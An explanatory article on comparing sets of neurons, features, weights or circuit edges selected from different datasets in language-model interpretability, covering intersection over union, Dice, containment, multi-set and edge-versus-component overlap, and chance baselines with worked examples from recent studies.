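# Comparing sets of neurons or features found in different datasets

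## What is compared and how the sets are made

Interpretability research studies how a neural network's internal parts produce its output. Researchers often list the parts of a language model that matter most on one dataset, do the same for another dataset, and count how many parts appear on both lists. They usually measure the overlap with intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. They tend to take a high value as a sign that the model handles both datasets by the same mechanism, meaning that the same parts do the same jobs and connect in the same way. They tend to take a low value as a sign of different mechanisms.

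Anyone who wants to edit or remove one ability needs to know what else relies on the same parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) raises this concern about current editing methods. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) instead used overlap to find out whether language models keep language and reasoning apart as the human brain does.

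### Neurons, features and circuits

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's information separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read.

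A neuron is one unit inside an MLP, identified by its layer and its position within that layer. For each token it produces a number, its activation, which sets how strongly the neuron adds its own fixed pattern to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) traces neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The neuron promotes the token "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel.

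Neurons that respond to apparently unrelated inputs persuaded much of the field to work with features instead. A feature is a direction in a model's activations, in other words a particular mixture of many values, that responds to some property of the input, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers often find features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. From an activation vector x the autoencoder computes

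z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and the W's and b's are numbers that the autoencoder learned in training. It then rebuilds the original vector as W_dec z + b_dec. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, used autoencoders with 131,000 features for each layer of a small Llama model, of which at most 32 are active on any one token.

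Researchers have recently become interested in neurons again. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through a Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9% (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can study most neurons directly, without a second network in between. Overlap studies now use both neurons and features, along with coarser units (whole attention heads and MLPs) and finer ones (individual weights).

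A circuit is a subset of a model's components, together with the connections (edges) between them, that reproduces some behaviour. An edge from one neuron to another means the first neuron's output affects the second's activation. Subject–verb agreement is a standard test case. After "The parents", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and a circuit for this might connect neurons that detect a plural subject to neurons that make plural verbs more likely.

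Researchers test a circuit by ablating parts of the model, which means removing or replacing those parts' activations, and seeing how the output changes. In the simplest case, they set one neuron's activation to zero and check whether the model's preference for "are" shrinks. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists other replacement values, including the neuron's average activation, its activation on a different input, and random noise.

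Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compute it as

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

where m is the average gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb, and "nothing" means that every unit is ablated. If the gap is 4 in the intact model, 0 with everything ablated and 3 with only the circuit running, faithfulness is 0.75. On four versions of the agreement task, about 200 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B were enough to bring it close to 1.

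### From a dataset to a set of neurons

The first step is to run the model on a dataset. Han and colleagues built 46 datasets of minimal pairs, which are nearly identical inputs with different right answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Every unit then gets an importance score, which can be computed in several ways.

Of the ways to choose a set, counting how often each unit is active takes the least computation. Andrylie and colleagues did this for each feature on texts in 15 languages. They kept a feature if it was active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in some language, unless its rate in a second language reached half its highest rate. Of about two million features, 540 passed. A unit could respond to French text without affecting the output, so they also suppressed the selected features, and the model became worse at predicting text in the corresponding language.

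Ablation measures the effect directly. In one version, activation patching, researchers run the model on one input of a pair, replace a single unit's activation with its activation from the other input, and record how much the output changes. Each unit requires a separate run, which takes a lot of compute for models like Li and Subramani's, which have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

Large studies therefore tend to estimate the effect from gradients. Attribution patching takes the difference in a neuron's activation between the two inputs and multiplies it by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that activation changes. A neuron whose activation differs by 2 and whose gradient is 0.3 scores 0.6. This method scores all neurons at once, but it assumes that the model responds linearly to changes in activation. EAP-IG refines it by averaging the gradient over several points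 between the two inputs. RelP, another refinement, replaces the gradient with a signal that keeps the total score constant as it passes back from layer to layer.

Another method is sparse probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier on the neurons' activations, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, and select the neurons that keep sizeable weights. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) applies this method to the 9,216 neurons of BERT, an older language model, to find those that help detect machine-written text. The classifier finds neurons that carry information, whether or not the model uses it.

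A cutoff turns the scores into a set. It may be a number of units, a share of them or a minimum score, and it may apply to the whole model or to each layer separately. Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons. Li and Subramani took the top-scoring units on each of 1,000 examples (the top 10% in their main results) and kept those selected on at least half of the examples.

The researchers repeat these steps on the second dataset and compare the two lists of labels. Each label must refer to the same neuron or feature in both lists. Neuron 2760 of layer 28 in one model has no particular relation to the neuron with that label in a separately trained model, and the same is true of features from two separately trained autoencoders. Even within one model, researchers can count neurons differently. Arora and colleagues count one neuron at two places in a sentence as two nodes, so the overlap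 between two of their circuits would not be an overlap between sets of neurons.

Suppose a researcher can select from all 10,000 neurons in a model, which make up the candidate pool. She scores all of them on dataset A and keeps the top 100, then does the same on dataset B, and finds 25 neurons on both lists. Each list has 75 neurons that are not on the other, so 175 neurons are on at least one list, and the IoU is 25/175, or about 0.14.

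### What a set depends on

Which neurons count as "addition neurons" depends on the model, the data, the score and the cutoff. Li and Subramani ran two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, on the same tasks in the same models with the same cutoff. For a single task, the two methods' sets had an average IoU of 0.23 for attention heads and MLPs, and 0.16 for neurons. Under EAP-IG alone, the head-and-MLP sets for two different tasks had an IoU of 0.56, so changing the score altered these sets more than changing the task did.

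The overlap between sets also depends on the cutoff for including neurons. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the neurons involved in the same arithmetic written as symbols, as code and as word problems. The overlap among the three sets rose as each set grew to about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, then fell as the sets grew further. Results also vary by model. Han and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for formal, physical and social reasoning in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. In GPT-2, an early model that performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, they found only a split between language and everything else.

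A set also reflects an average over its dataset, and the neurons or features that score highly on a single example can be very different. In Li and Subramani's neuron-level results, the task's set typically included only about 4% of the neurons that scored highly on any one example.

### Three kinds of comparison

Researchers report the same statistic for different kinds of comparisons. Sometimes the two datasets are separate samples from the same source, such as two sets of 1,000 addition problems. If the neurons or features found in them don't fully overlap, the difference is sampling noise. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) resamples its data to set a noise floor for its tests of whether a circuit works on other data.

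More often the task stays the same and the data change. The same work compares circuits for different variants of one task, and the top 5% of edges had a mean IoU between 0.30 and 0.66, depending on the task, the model and what varied. The BERT study kept the task of detecting machine-written text but changed the model that had written it, and the IoU ranged from 0 to 0.24. The IoU was at least 0.08 between sets for two instruction-tuned generators (models with extra training in following requests), and at most 0.05 between a set for an instruction-tuned generator and a set for a base one. Judged by the selected neurons, what a person sees as one task may be two or more.

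Other studies compare different tasks. Han and colleagues found an average overlap of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain, such as two kinds of formal reasoning, and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) also tests whether a circuit for one task can do another. Its circuits for parsing arithmetic expressions and for parsing sentences were sometimes neighbours when the researchers grouped circuits by similarity, but neither circuit could do the other's task.

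Comparisons between languages need particular care, because a set may be for a language itself or for one task in that language. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) takes the top 2% of neurons for each of several languages and reports an IoU of at most 0.0029 in three models. Two random sets of that size would have an IoU of about 0.01, so the selection method probably reduces the overlap. Andrylie and colleagues select only features that are specific to a single language, so their French and Hindi sets cannot share a member in any model.

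### Another use of intersection over union

Interpretability researchers also use IoU to label a single neuron, which has little in common with comparing sets of neurons except the formula. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) studied networks that classify images. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of all image locations. They enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the image, marked the regions above that level, and compared them with regions that people had labelled "lamp", "wheel" and so on. The IoU was the total area in both regions across all images, divided by the total area in either. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeded 0.04.

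Those sets contain pixels, and the score describes what one unit responds to. Here we compare sets of neurons, features, edges or weights, and the score describes how much two selections agree. A threshold such as 0.04 that is used for one kind of comparison does not apply to the other.

### A recent case: arithmetic in four languages

Language models are worse at mathematics in some languages than in others. In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model uses the same parameters for mathematics in each language. They ran three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on school-level word problems in English and on machine translations of those problems into German, French and Hindi.

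They compared individual weights. A weight's score is its absolute value multiplied by the magnitude of the signal that arrives through it, summed over the examples. In each layer, they took the top-scoring share of weights on mathematics problems and removed any that were also in the top-scoring share on general reading or knowledge questions. The remaining weights formed the "math-specific" set for that language. They then computed the IoU between these sets for every pair of languages.

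The overlap was highest in the middle of the model and well above a random baseline except in the first and last few layers. French and German overlapped most. Hindi overlapped less with English than with German or French. The researchers offer two explanations for this. One is that the model has a shared way of working outside English. The other is that the English set is the largest, which enlarges the union and lowers the IoU even if nothing else differs.

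They also checked that the weights matter by setting them to zero. In the smallest model, at a cutoff of 0.1%, this cut accuracy on the word problems by 82% of its starting value in English and 76% in Hindi, while reading comprehension fell by less than 4%. Zeroing random portions of a set did damage roughly in proportion to their size, so the effect doesn't come from just a few weights. Zeroing about 16,000 weights in a Qwen model instead raised its English score by 19%, but only by 5% when the grading was more lenient about answer format, so some of the "math" weights evidently had more to do with how the model lays out its answers.

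There is good evidence that the sets of weights for different languages partly overlap, but weaker evidence that the shared weights have the same function in every language. The score does not depend on whether an answer is right, and the smallest model solved just 29 of the 200 Hindi test problems, so its Hindi set probably comes mostly from problems it gets wrong. Shomali and colleagues zeroed whole sets and random portions of them, but not the shared weights alone. Zeroing only those weights would have shown whether arithmetic in both languages depends on them.

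## Intersection over union, related measures and set size

Shomali and colleagues gave two explanations for the low overlap between their Hindi and English sets. One was that the English set was larger, and a difference in size limits how high the IoU can be, regardless of how the model works. Researchers also use several measures, often all called "overlap", that can give very different numbers for the same two sets.

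### The measures and how to convert between them

Suppose set A has a units, set B has b units, and s units are in both. Then

IoU = s / (a + b − s).

The sum a + b counts every shared unit twice, so the formula subtracts s once. Grove Karl Gilbert used this ratio in 1884 to score predictions, and Paul Jaccard later arrived at it independently.

The Dice coefficient, 2s / (a + b), is the number of shared units divided by the average size of the two sets. Containment is the number of shared units divided by the size of one named set, so s/a is the proportion of A that is also in B. The overlap coefficient, or intersection over minimum, always divides by the size of the smaller set. For two top-k lists, the shared fraction is s/k.

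Take the researcher's two lists of 100 neurons with 25 in common, and compare them with a set of 100 neurons that lies wholly inside a set of 1,000:

| Measure | Formula | 25 shared, sizes 100 and 100 | 100 shared, sizes 100 and 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU (Jaccard index) | s / (a + b − s) | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Dice coefficient | 2s / (a + b) | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Containment of A in B | s / a | 0.25 | 1.00 |
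| Containment of B in A | s / b | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Overlap coefficient | s / min(a, b) | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Shared fraction | s / k | 0.25 | needs equal sizes |

For the two lists of 100, the IoU is 0.143 and every other measure is 0.25. A reader who sees "14% overlap" in one paper and "25% overlap" in another could think the findings differ, even though the sets overlap equally. The lists would have to share 40 neurons to have an IoU of 0.25.

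IoU and Dice always convert into each other. If J is the IoU and u is the size of the union, then a + b = u + s, so Dice is 2s / (u + s). Dividing the top and bottom by u gives

Dice = 2J / (1 + J), and in the other direction J = Dice / (2 − Dice).

When the sets are the same size, Dice equals the shared fraction o, so the IoU is J = o / (2 − o). Two lists that share half their neurons have an IoU of 0.33, and an IoU of 0.5 requires them to share two-thirds. The difference between o and J shrinks as o approaches 1, and lists that share 90% of their neurons have an IoU of 0.82.

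IoU can be converted to the shared fraction for a single pair of sets, but not for an average over pairs. Suppose two lists are identical and another two have nothing in common. The mean shared fraction and the mean IoU are both 0.5. If both pairs instead share half their neurons, the mean shared fraction is still 0.5, but the mean IoU is 0.33. Converting a mean IoU therefore gives only an upper limit for the mean shared fraction. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*, for example, the lowest mean IoU between circuits for variants of one task was 0.30, so these circuits shared at most 46% of their edges on average.

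A formula from the psychologist Amos Tversky shows how the measures are related:

s / (s + α(a − s) + β(b − s)).

Here a − s is the number of units found only in A, and b − s is the number found only in B. Setting α and β to 1 gives IoU, and setting both to ½ gives Dice. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives the containment of A in B, which ignores the units found only in B. Choosing a measure therefore means deciding how much the unshared units on each side should count against the overlap.

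None of these measures counts the units that are in neither set. In the researcher's example, 9,825 of the 10,000 neurons are on neither list. If she counted those as agreement, the similarity would be 0.985, but it would still be 0.98 for two lists of the same sizes with no neuron in common. IoU is more informative for small sets because it leaves these neurons out. For the same reason, she can't work out from the IoU alone how much overlap to expect by chance, which depends on the size of the candidate pool.

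IoU has a technical advantage over Dice for grouping many circuits by similarity. Some clustering methods assume that the distance between two sets is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third set. This always holds for 1 − IoU but can fail for 1 − Dice. For example, the Dice distance between a set containing only neuron 1 and a set containing only neuron 2 is 1, but each is 1/3 from the set containing both neurons, and those distances add up to only 2/3.

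### Unequal set sizes

Two sets cannot share more units than the smaller one has, and their union is at least as large as the larger one. The IoU therefore cannot exceed the smaller size divided by the larger. A set of 100 neurons wholly inside a set of 1,000 has an IoU of 0.1, the highest possible for those sizes. Two sets of 100 neurons have a higher IoU if they share at least 19.

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of language models that grade text. Using five different cutoffs, they looked for the attention heads and MLPs that a model uses to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, both when it gives a rating from 1 to 5 and when it answers yes or no. In Google's Gemma-3-12B, the strictest cutoff gave 28 components and the loosest gave 177, and each set contained the one before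 it. The IoU between the smallest and largest sets is 28/177, or 0.16, even though both come from the same scores on the same data.

Set size could similarly affect comparisons between languages. Suppose the Hindi and German sets have 1,000 weights each and the English set has 1,500, and that the Hindi set shares 400 weights with each of the others. The IoU is 0.25 between Hindi and German but 0.19 between Hindi and English. Dividing the number of shared weights by the size of the Hindi set gives 0.4 in both cases. With real data, this second measure would help separate the two explanations that Shomali and colleagues offered. If the larger English set still contained a smaller share of the Hindi weights than the German set did, size could not be the reason for its lower IoU.

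If t is the containment of A in B, then

IoU = t / (1 + b/a − t).

When half of A is in B, the IoU is 0.33 if the sets are the same size, and 0.048 if B is ten times as large. *LSH Ensemble* (2016), a method for searching very large collections of sets, groups the sets by size and gives each group its own IoU threshold, because the same IoU corresponds to different levels of containment (the share of A that is in B) in small and large sets. A rule such as "an IoU above 0.3 means the same circuit" would likewise require different levels of containment for circuits of different sizes.

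Researchers can avoid the limit by taking the same number of units from each dataset, as in a top-100 list, but the tasks may not depend on the same number of units. If one task relies on 40 neurons and another on 100, the first task's top 100 includes 60 neurons that hardly matter to it. Any overlap between those 60 and the other list is mostly due to chance or to neurons that activate on any text. Selecting units by a minimum score avoids adding such neurons but produces sets of different sizes. Neither rule is better in every case, so it helps to compute the overlap under both.

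### Containment and nested sets

IoU suits comparisons where neither set has a special role. Containment is more useful when one set may be part of the other, as when a hard task requires everything an easy task does and more. The IoU might then be low, but nearly all of the easy task's neurons would be in the hard task's set.

Computer scientists used both measures to compare web pages in the 1990s. Princeton University's teaching notes *Finding near-duplicate documents* describe a 1997 method from Andrei Broder and colleagues that treats a document as a set of short word sequences. The "resemblance" of two documents is their IoU, and the "containment" of A in B is the share of A's sequences that also occur in B. A page copied into a long book would have high containment in the book but low resemblance to it.

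Biologists have the same problem with sets of genes, where a narrow category often sits inside a broad one. *Enrichment Map*, a program that draws networks of related gene sets, lets users choose between IoU and the overlap coefficient. The overlap coefficient of a narrow category and a broad one that contains it is always 1, so the network links them. IoU tends to connect sets of similar size, so with IoU these links are often missing. *The Pathway Coexpression Network* uses the overlap coefficient for the same reason.

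In interpretability, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, used containment to compare the neurons that matter for different languages. By "neuron" they mean a row or column of any weight matrix, including those in attention heads, which is broader than a unit of an MLP. They set each neuron to zero, measured how much its layer's output changed, and kept the neurons whose effect passed a threshold on every document in a language. For languages x and y, with neuron sets N_x and N_y, they then computed

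overlap(x, y) = |N_x ∩ N_y| / |N_y|,

where the vertical bars stand for the number of neurons in a set. The result depends on the order of the languages, since overlap(x, y) divides by the size of y's set and overlap(y, x) by the size of x's.

In the models Vicuna and Mistral, Zhao and colleagues found that English had limited overlap with other languages, which they took as a sign that it has many neurons of its own. They also found more overlap within language families, and gave Spanish, French and English as an example. Both findings can be true if overlap is measured asymmetrically. Suppose English had 1,000 neurons and French 200, with 120 in common. Then 60% of the French neurons would also be English ones, but only 12% of the English neurons would be French. The IoU would be 0.11, and a reader could not tell from it that most of the French set was inside the English one.

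Feldhus and colleagues used containment to test whether the components that models use to judge text also help them check facts. They took the components common to three grading tasks and measured what share were also in a circuit for deciding whether a factual claim is true. With 200 edges in each circuit, the share was 78% or 92% in Gemma-3-12B and 49% or 64% in Qwen2.5-7B, depending on how many examples they used. Random sets of the same size would have contained about 5%. IoU would have been a poor choice because a fact-checking circuit also needs components that retrieve facts, and those would have lowered the score.

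Containment has the opposite weakness to IoU, because a larger set tends to contain more of any other set. In a model with 10,000 neurons, a random set of 5,000 would contain about half of any list, so a containment of 0.5 is unremarkable for a set of that size but impressive for a set of 100. The overlap coefficient has this weakness too, and it doesn't show which set is smaller. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) reports it alongside the IoU for circuits that edit strings, which is more informative than either number alone.

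### More than two sets

A study with many datasets can compare the sets in pairs or all at once. Suppose ten sets of 1,000 neurons all share the same 800, and the other 200 in each set are in no other set. Any two sets have 800 neurons in common and 1,200 in total, so their IoU is 0.67.

The ten-way IoU is the number of neurons in all ten sets divided by the number in at least one of them, which is 800 / (800 + 10 × 200), or 0.29. Each set is still 80% core neurons, and the overlap between any two sets is unchanged. The IoU would be 0.57 with three sets and 0.44 with five, because each additional set adds 200 neurons to the union and none to the core. A ten-way IoU from one paper is therefore not comparable with a pairwise IoU from another.

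In practice the core usually shrinks as well, since a neuron that just misses the cutoff on one dataset is no longer in every set. If each core neuron independently had a 95% chance of being in each set, only about 60% would be in all ten. Zhao and colleagues applied a similarly strict rule within each language, requiring a neuron to pass the threshold on every document. The more documents they used, the fewer neurons could pass. Neurons common to all the languages made up only 0.02% of the total.

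A high average pairwise IoU can suggest that several tasks have a common core of neurons even when no neuron is in every task's set. For example, suppose 1,500 neurons are divided into three blocks of 500, and each of three tasks has a set made up of a different two blocks. Every pair of sets shares one block and has an IoU of 0.33, but no neuron is in all three sets.

To avoid both problems, she could count how many sets each neuron belongs to. In the ten-set example, 800 neurons are in all ten sets and 2,000 are in only one. In the three-block example, each of the 1,500 neurons is in exactly two sets. Li and Subramani's rule, which keeps neurons that score highly on at least half of the examples, applies a cutoff to this kind of count.

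### Removing general-purpose units

Some neurons matter for almost any text, and researchers looking for what is specific to a task often remove them. The removal itself changes the IoU because it changes the sets being compared. Shomali and colleagues, for instance, removed the weights that also scored highly on reading or general knowledge questions.

Suppose that 500 of the 800 core neurons in the ten-set example are general-purpose. Removing them leaves 300 neurons in the core and 500 in each set. Any two sets then share 300 out of 700 neurons, so their IoU falls from 0.67 to 0.43, and the ten-way IoU falls from 0.29 to 0.13, although the model and tasks are unchanged. The higher figures measure how much the tasks share in total, and the lower ones measure how much they share beyond what most text requires. Either may be appropriate, but a paper that gives only the lower figures could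 lead readers to think that the tasks have less in common than they do.

Removing units can also raise the IoU. If the researcher instead removes 100 of the 200 neurons unique to each set, any two sets share 800 out of 1,000 neurons, and the IoU rises to 0.8. The IoU falls if the proportion of removed neurons that were in both sets is higher than the original IoU, and rises if it is lower. The direction is hard to predict when the general-purpose list differs between datasets, since a neuron may drop out of one set but stay in the other.

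### Components and the edges between them

The overlap between two circuits can also differ greatly depending on whether researchers compare their components or their connections. Feldhus and colleagues measured both in five models on five grading tasks: whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one sentence follows from another, how similar two sentences are, how helpful a reply is, and how positive a review is. For each task, they made pairs of prompts with opposite correct answers, such as a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one.

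They scored the edges between components with a version of attribution patching that combines the sending component's activations with the gradient at the receiving component. The output they tracked was the model's expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by the probability the model gives each. They kept the top-scoring edges for each task and listed the attention heads and MLPs at the ends of those edges. They computed one IoU for the edges and another for the components, ignoring where in the prompt each one was active.

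With 200 edges per circuit in Gemma-3-12B, the component IoU was 0.61 between grammar and entailment, 0.62 between entailment and similarity, and 0.49 between grammar and helpfulness. The edge IoU ranged from 0.16 to 0.42 across six pairs of tasks. For every pair, the component IoU was well above the edge IoU at every cutoff. In the two larger models described as modular, with 14 and 27 billion parameters, the circuits for different tasks overlapped even less in their edges but still used mostly the same components.

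Two circuits can have the same components but different edges. For example, if one circuit connects component W to Y and X to Z, and another connects W to Z and X to Y, their component IoU is 1 but they have no edge in common. Chance also contributes to the gap between component IoU and edge IoU. A model has far fewer components than possible edges, so two random selections of components are more likely to overlap than two random selections of edges.

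The component IoU can also be lower than the edge IoU. This can happen when two circuits share a few densely connected components and each has some extra edges leading elsewhere. Feldhus and colleagues found an example when they reworded the instructions for the entailment task. With 50 edges per circuit in Gemma-3-12B, the circuits before and after the change had an edge IoU of 0.54 and a component IoU of 0.51. More often, the component IoU was higher. When they also renamed the labels in the prompt for the similarity task, the edge IoU in Qwen2.5-7B was 0.18 and the component IoU was 0.45.

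A mechanism includes how its parts connect, so shared edges are more direct evidence of a shared mechanism than shared components are. Whole components are also coarse, because an MLP contains thousands of neurons and two tasks could use entirely different neurons in the same MLP. But a low edge IoU may exaggerate the difference between two circuits. Feldhus and colleagues suspect that larger models have several equivalent routes between the same components, and that small changes in the data affect which of them make the top 200.

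As well as measuring overlap, the researchers tested what the shared components do. In one experiment, they recorded these components' activations while the model gave a text five stars, then inserted them while it answered a yes-or-no question to which it would otherwise have said no. Qwen2.5-7B then changed its answer to yes at least 99% of the time for four of the five tasks. Gemma-3-27B did so 97% of the time for sentence similarity but at most about 5% of the time for the other four. The researchers think that the later, format-specific parts of the model often fail to pass the judgement on. They acknowledge that the shared components may instead work differently for different answer formats, in which case the overlap would be real but would not reflect a shared function.

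### Reporting an overlap

Readers can calculate any of these measures if a paper gives both set sizes and the number of shared units. The paper should also state the cutoff that produced the sets and the formula, since "overlap" may mean IoU, containment or a shared fraction. The researcher with two lists of 100 could write: "We took the 100 highest-scoring of 10,000 neurons on each dataset. The two lists share 25 neurons (IoU = 25/175 = 0.14)."

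When researchers compare more than two sets, they should state how many there are and whether the overlap figure is a pairwise average or a single value for all of them. If they removed general-purpose units, they should give the set sizes and the shared count before and after removal. For circuits, they should report components and edges separately, because the number of shared components doesn't determine the number of shared edges.

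## Overlap expected by chance and the choice of baseline

Two lists of neurons can share members by chance, even if the datasets behind them have nothing in common. How many they share depends on the length of the lists and the number of neurons they were chosen from. An IoU of 0.14 could therefore be far above chance or no better than chance. To find out, researchers compare it with a baseline, the overlap they would expect if the two datasets had nothing relevant in common. Random sets give the simplest baseline, but it is usually too low, so an overlap that easily exceeds it may not exceed a more realistic one.

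### Two random sets

Suppose a computer draws a set A of a units and a set B of b units at random from a pool of N. Each unit in A has a b/N chance of also being in B, so on average the sets share

ab / N

units. For two lists of 100 neurons from a pool of 10,000, that is 1 neuron. The researcher's lists share 25.

If both sets take the same fraction p of the pool, each has pN units. They share p²N units on average, and their union has about 2pN − p²N. Dividing the first by the second gives the chance IoU:

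p / (2 − p).

| Share of the pool in each set (p) | Shared fraction by chance | IoU by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.026 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 |

An IoU of 0.25 is about fifty times the value expected by chance when each set contains the top 1% of neurons, but exactly the value expected by chance when each contains the top 40%.

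If the sets contain different fractions of the pool, p and q, the chance IoU is pq / (p + q − pq). *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* (Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues, 2019) proves that this is the exact average when each unit enters each set independently. A unit in at least one set is in both with probability pq / (p + q − pq), so the average proportion is the same however many such units there are. The fixed length of a top-100 list makes the true average slightly higher than the formula gives, by about 0.00002 in the researcher's example.

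N should count only the units that could have appeared on the list. Many autoencoder features, for example, are never active on a given dataset, so they cannot be among its most active features. If only 2,000 of the 10,000 neurons ever score above zero, two lists of 100 drawn at random from those 2,000 share 5 neurons on average instead of 1.

### An overlap of 25% for the top 40% of neurons

In *SelectInfer*, Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) aimed to run language models on small devices by loading only the neurons a task needs. They ran Llama3.2-3B on 100 prompts for each of three tasks: answering questions, summarizing news articles and translating German into English. For each task, they selected the 40% of neurons in each layer with the highest total absolute activation. They report an overlap of 24–26% between tasks, averaged over the layers, and conclude that each task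 activates its own set of neurons.

The paper does not give a formula for the overlap, and the conclusion depends on it. There are three plausible candidates:

| If the 25% is | Chance value for the top 40% | Share of each set that is in the other | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| the IoU | 25% | 40% | equal |
| the shared fraction of each set | 40% | 25% | well below |
| the share of all neurons in the layer | 16% | 63% | well above |

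If the figure is an IoU, it is what random sets would give, so there is no sign that the tasks share more or fewer neurons than expected by chance. If it is the shared fraction, the tasks tend to use different neurons, as the researchers conclude. If it is a share of all the neurons in a layer, the tasks have most of their top neurons in common.

The same paper also reports a cross-task overlap of 68–72% for the top 40% of neurons, in the same model and on the same three kinds of task. Kabakibo and colleagues take this as evidence of a general-purpose core. The same formula applied to the same sets can't give both results. The higher figure can't be a share of all neurons, because two sets of 40% can have at most 40% of the layer in common. It could be the shared fraction. The tasks would then share 27–29% of all neurons, which is close to the lower figure, and both results would be well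 above chance. But this is a guess, and the researchers may have compared different sets in the two analyses.

They compare the lower figure with the overlap within a task. They split each dataset into ten chunks of ten prompts and found an average overlap between chunks of 58.6% for question answering and 69.5% for summarizing. An overlap of 24–26% between tasks looks low beside these values, but 68–72% is about as high as the overlap between two samples of one task. The within-task values would probably be higher with samples as large as those in the cross-task comparison, because ten prompts give a noisier ranking than 100.

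Kabakibo and colleagues did use random neurons as a baseline for performance. They loaded 70% of the neurons in Llama3.2-3B and used an existing method to choose which of the loaded neurons to compute. The model scored 11.60 on a question-answering test when they loaded the neurons they had selected, and 0.26 when they loaded a random 70%. The selected neurons clearly matter to the model, but these scores don't show whether the tasks share them more than chance would predict, and knowing that requires the formula.

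### The hypergeometric test

The expected overlap is an average, and random sets vary around it. Imagine the 10,000 neurons as balls, with the 100 on list A painted black and the others white. If someone draws 100 balls without looking, the number of black balls is the overlap between list A and a random list. For a pool of N and lists of length k, the probability of exactly r shared neurons is

P(r) = C(k, r) × C(N − k, k − r) / C(N, k),

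where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. The top of the fraction counts the draws with r black balls and k − r white ones, and the bottom counts all possible draws. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution.

If the researcher's lists were drawn at random, they would have a 36% chance of sharing no neurons, a 37% chance of sharing one, 19% of sharing two and 6% of sharing three. They would share four or more about 1.8% of the time, and 25 or more less than once in 10²⁸ draws. The p-value of the hypergeometric test is the probability that random lists overlap at least as much as the observed ones. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

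The test treats the size of each set as fixed. That suits top-k lists, but when the cutoff is a minimum score, the sizes also vary between datasets. Chung and colleagues developed their test for a similar case, in which biologists record where two species live and the number of sites for each species isn't fixed in advance. They warn that p-values from the hypergeometric distribution may be inaccurate in this case. One of their alternatives repeatedly resamples each species' record separately, which breaks any link between the two, and recalculates the IoU each time.

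### Correcting an overlap for chance

Instead of testing an overlap against chance, researchers can build chance into the measure. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposes an index of the form

(observed − expected) / (maximum − expected).

For two sets of size k that share r units, the index is (r − k²/N) / (k − k²/N). Identical sets score 1 and random sets score 0 on average. The researcher's lists score (25 − 1) / (100 − 1), or 0.24. The index would be 0, −0.25 or 0.38 for the three possible readings of the 25% in *SelectInfer*.

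Kuncheva was studying how to choose inputs for a classifier, such as the word frequencies that best identify spam. (In that field, a "feature" is an input variable.) In one example, two runs of a selection method each rank ten inputs, and their top-three lists have two inputs in common. The shared fraction is 0.67, but two random top-three lists would share 0.9 inputs on average, so the index is 0.52. When Kuncheva compared ten random rankings with one another, the IoU rose steadily as the lists grew longer, while the corrected index stayed near zero.

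The index needs two sets of equal size. Chung and colleagues subtract the chance IoU from the observed one, which works for sets of any size and gives 0.138 for the researcher's lists. But the highest possible value then depends on the cutoff, and is almost 1 for the top 1% of neurons but only 0.75 for the top 40%. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, review the many measures in the field and identify one that has all the properties they consider desirable. This measure also comes with confidence intervals, which researchers need to say that one method's selections are more consistent than another's.

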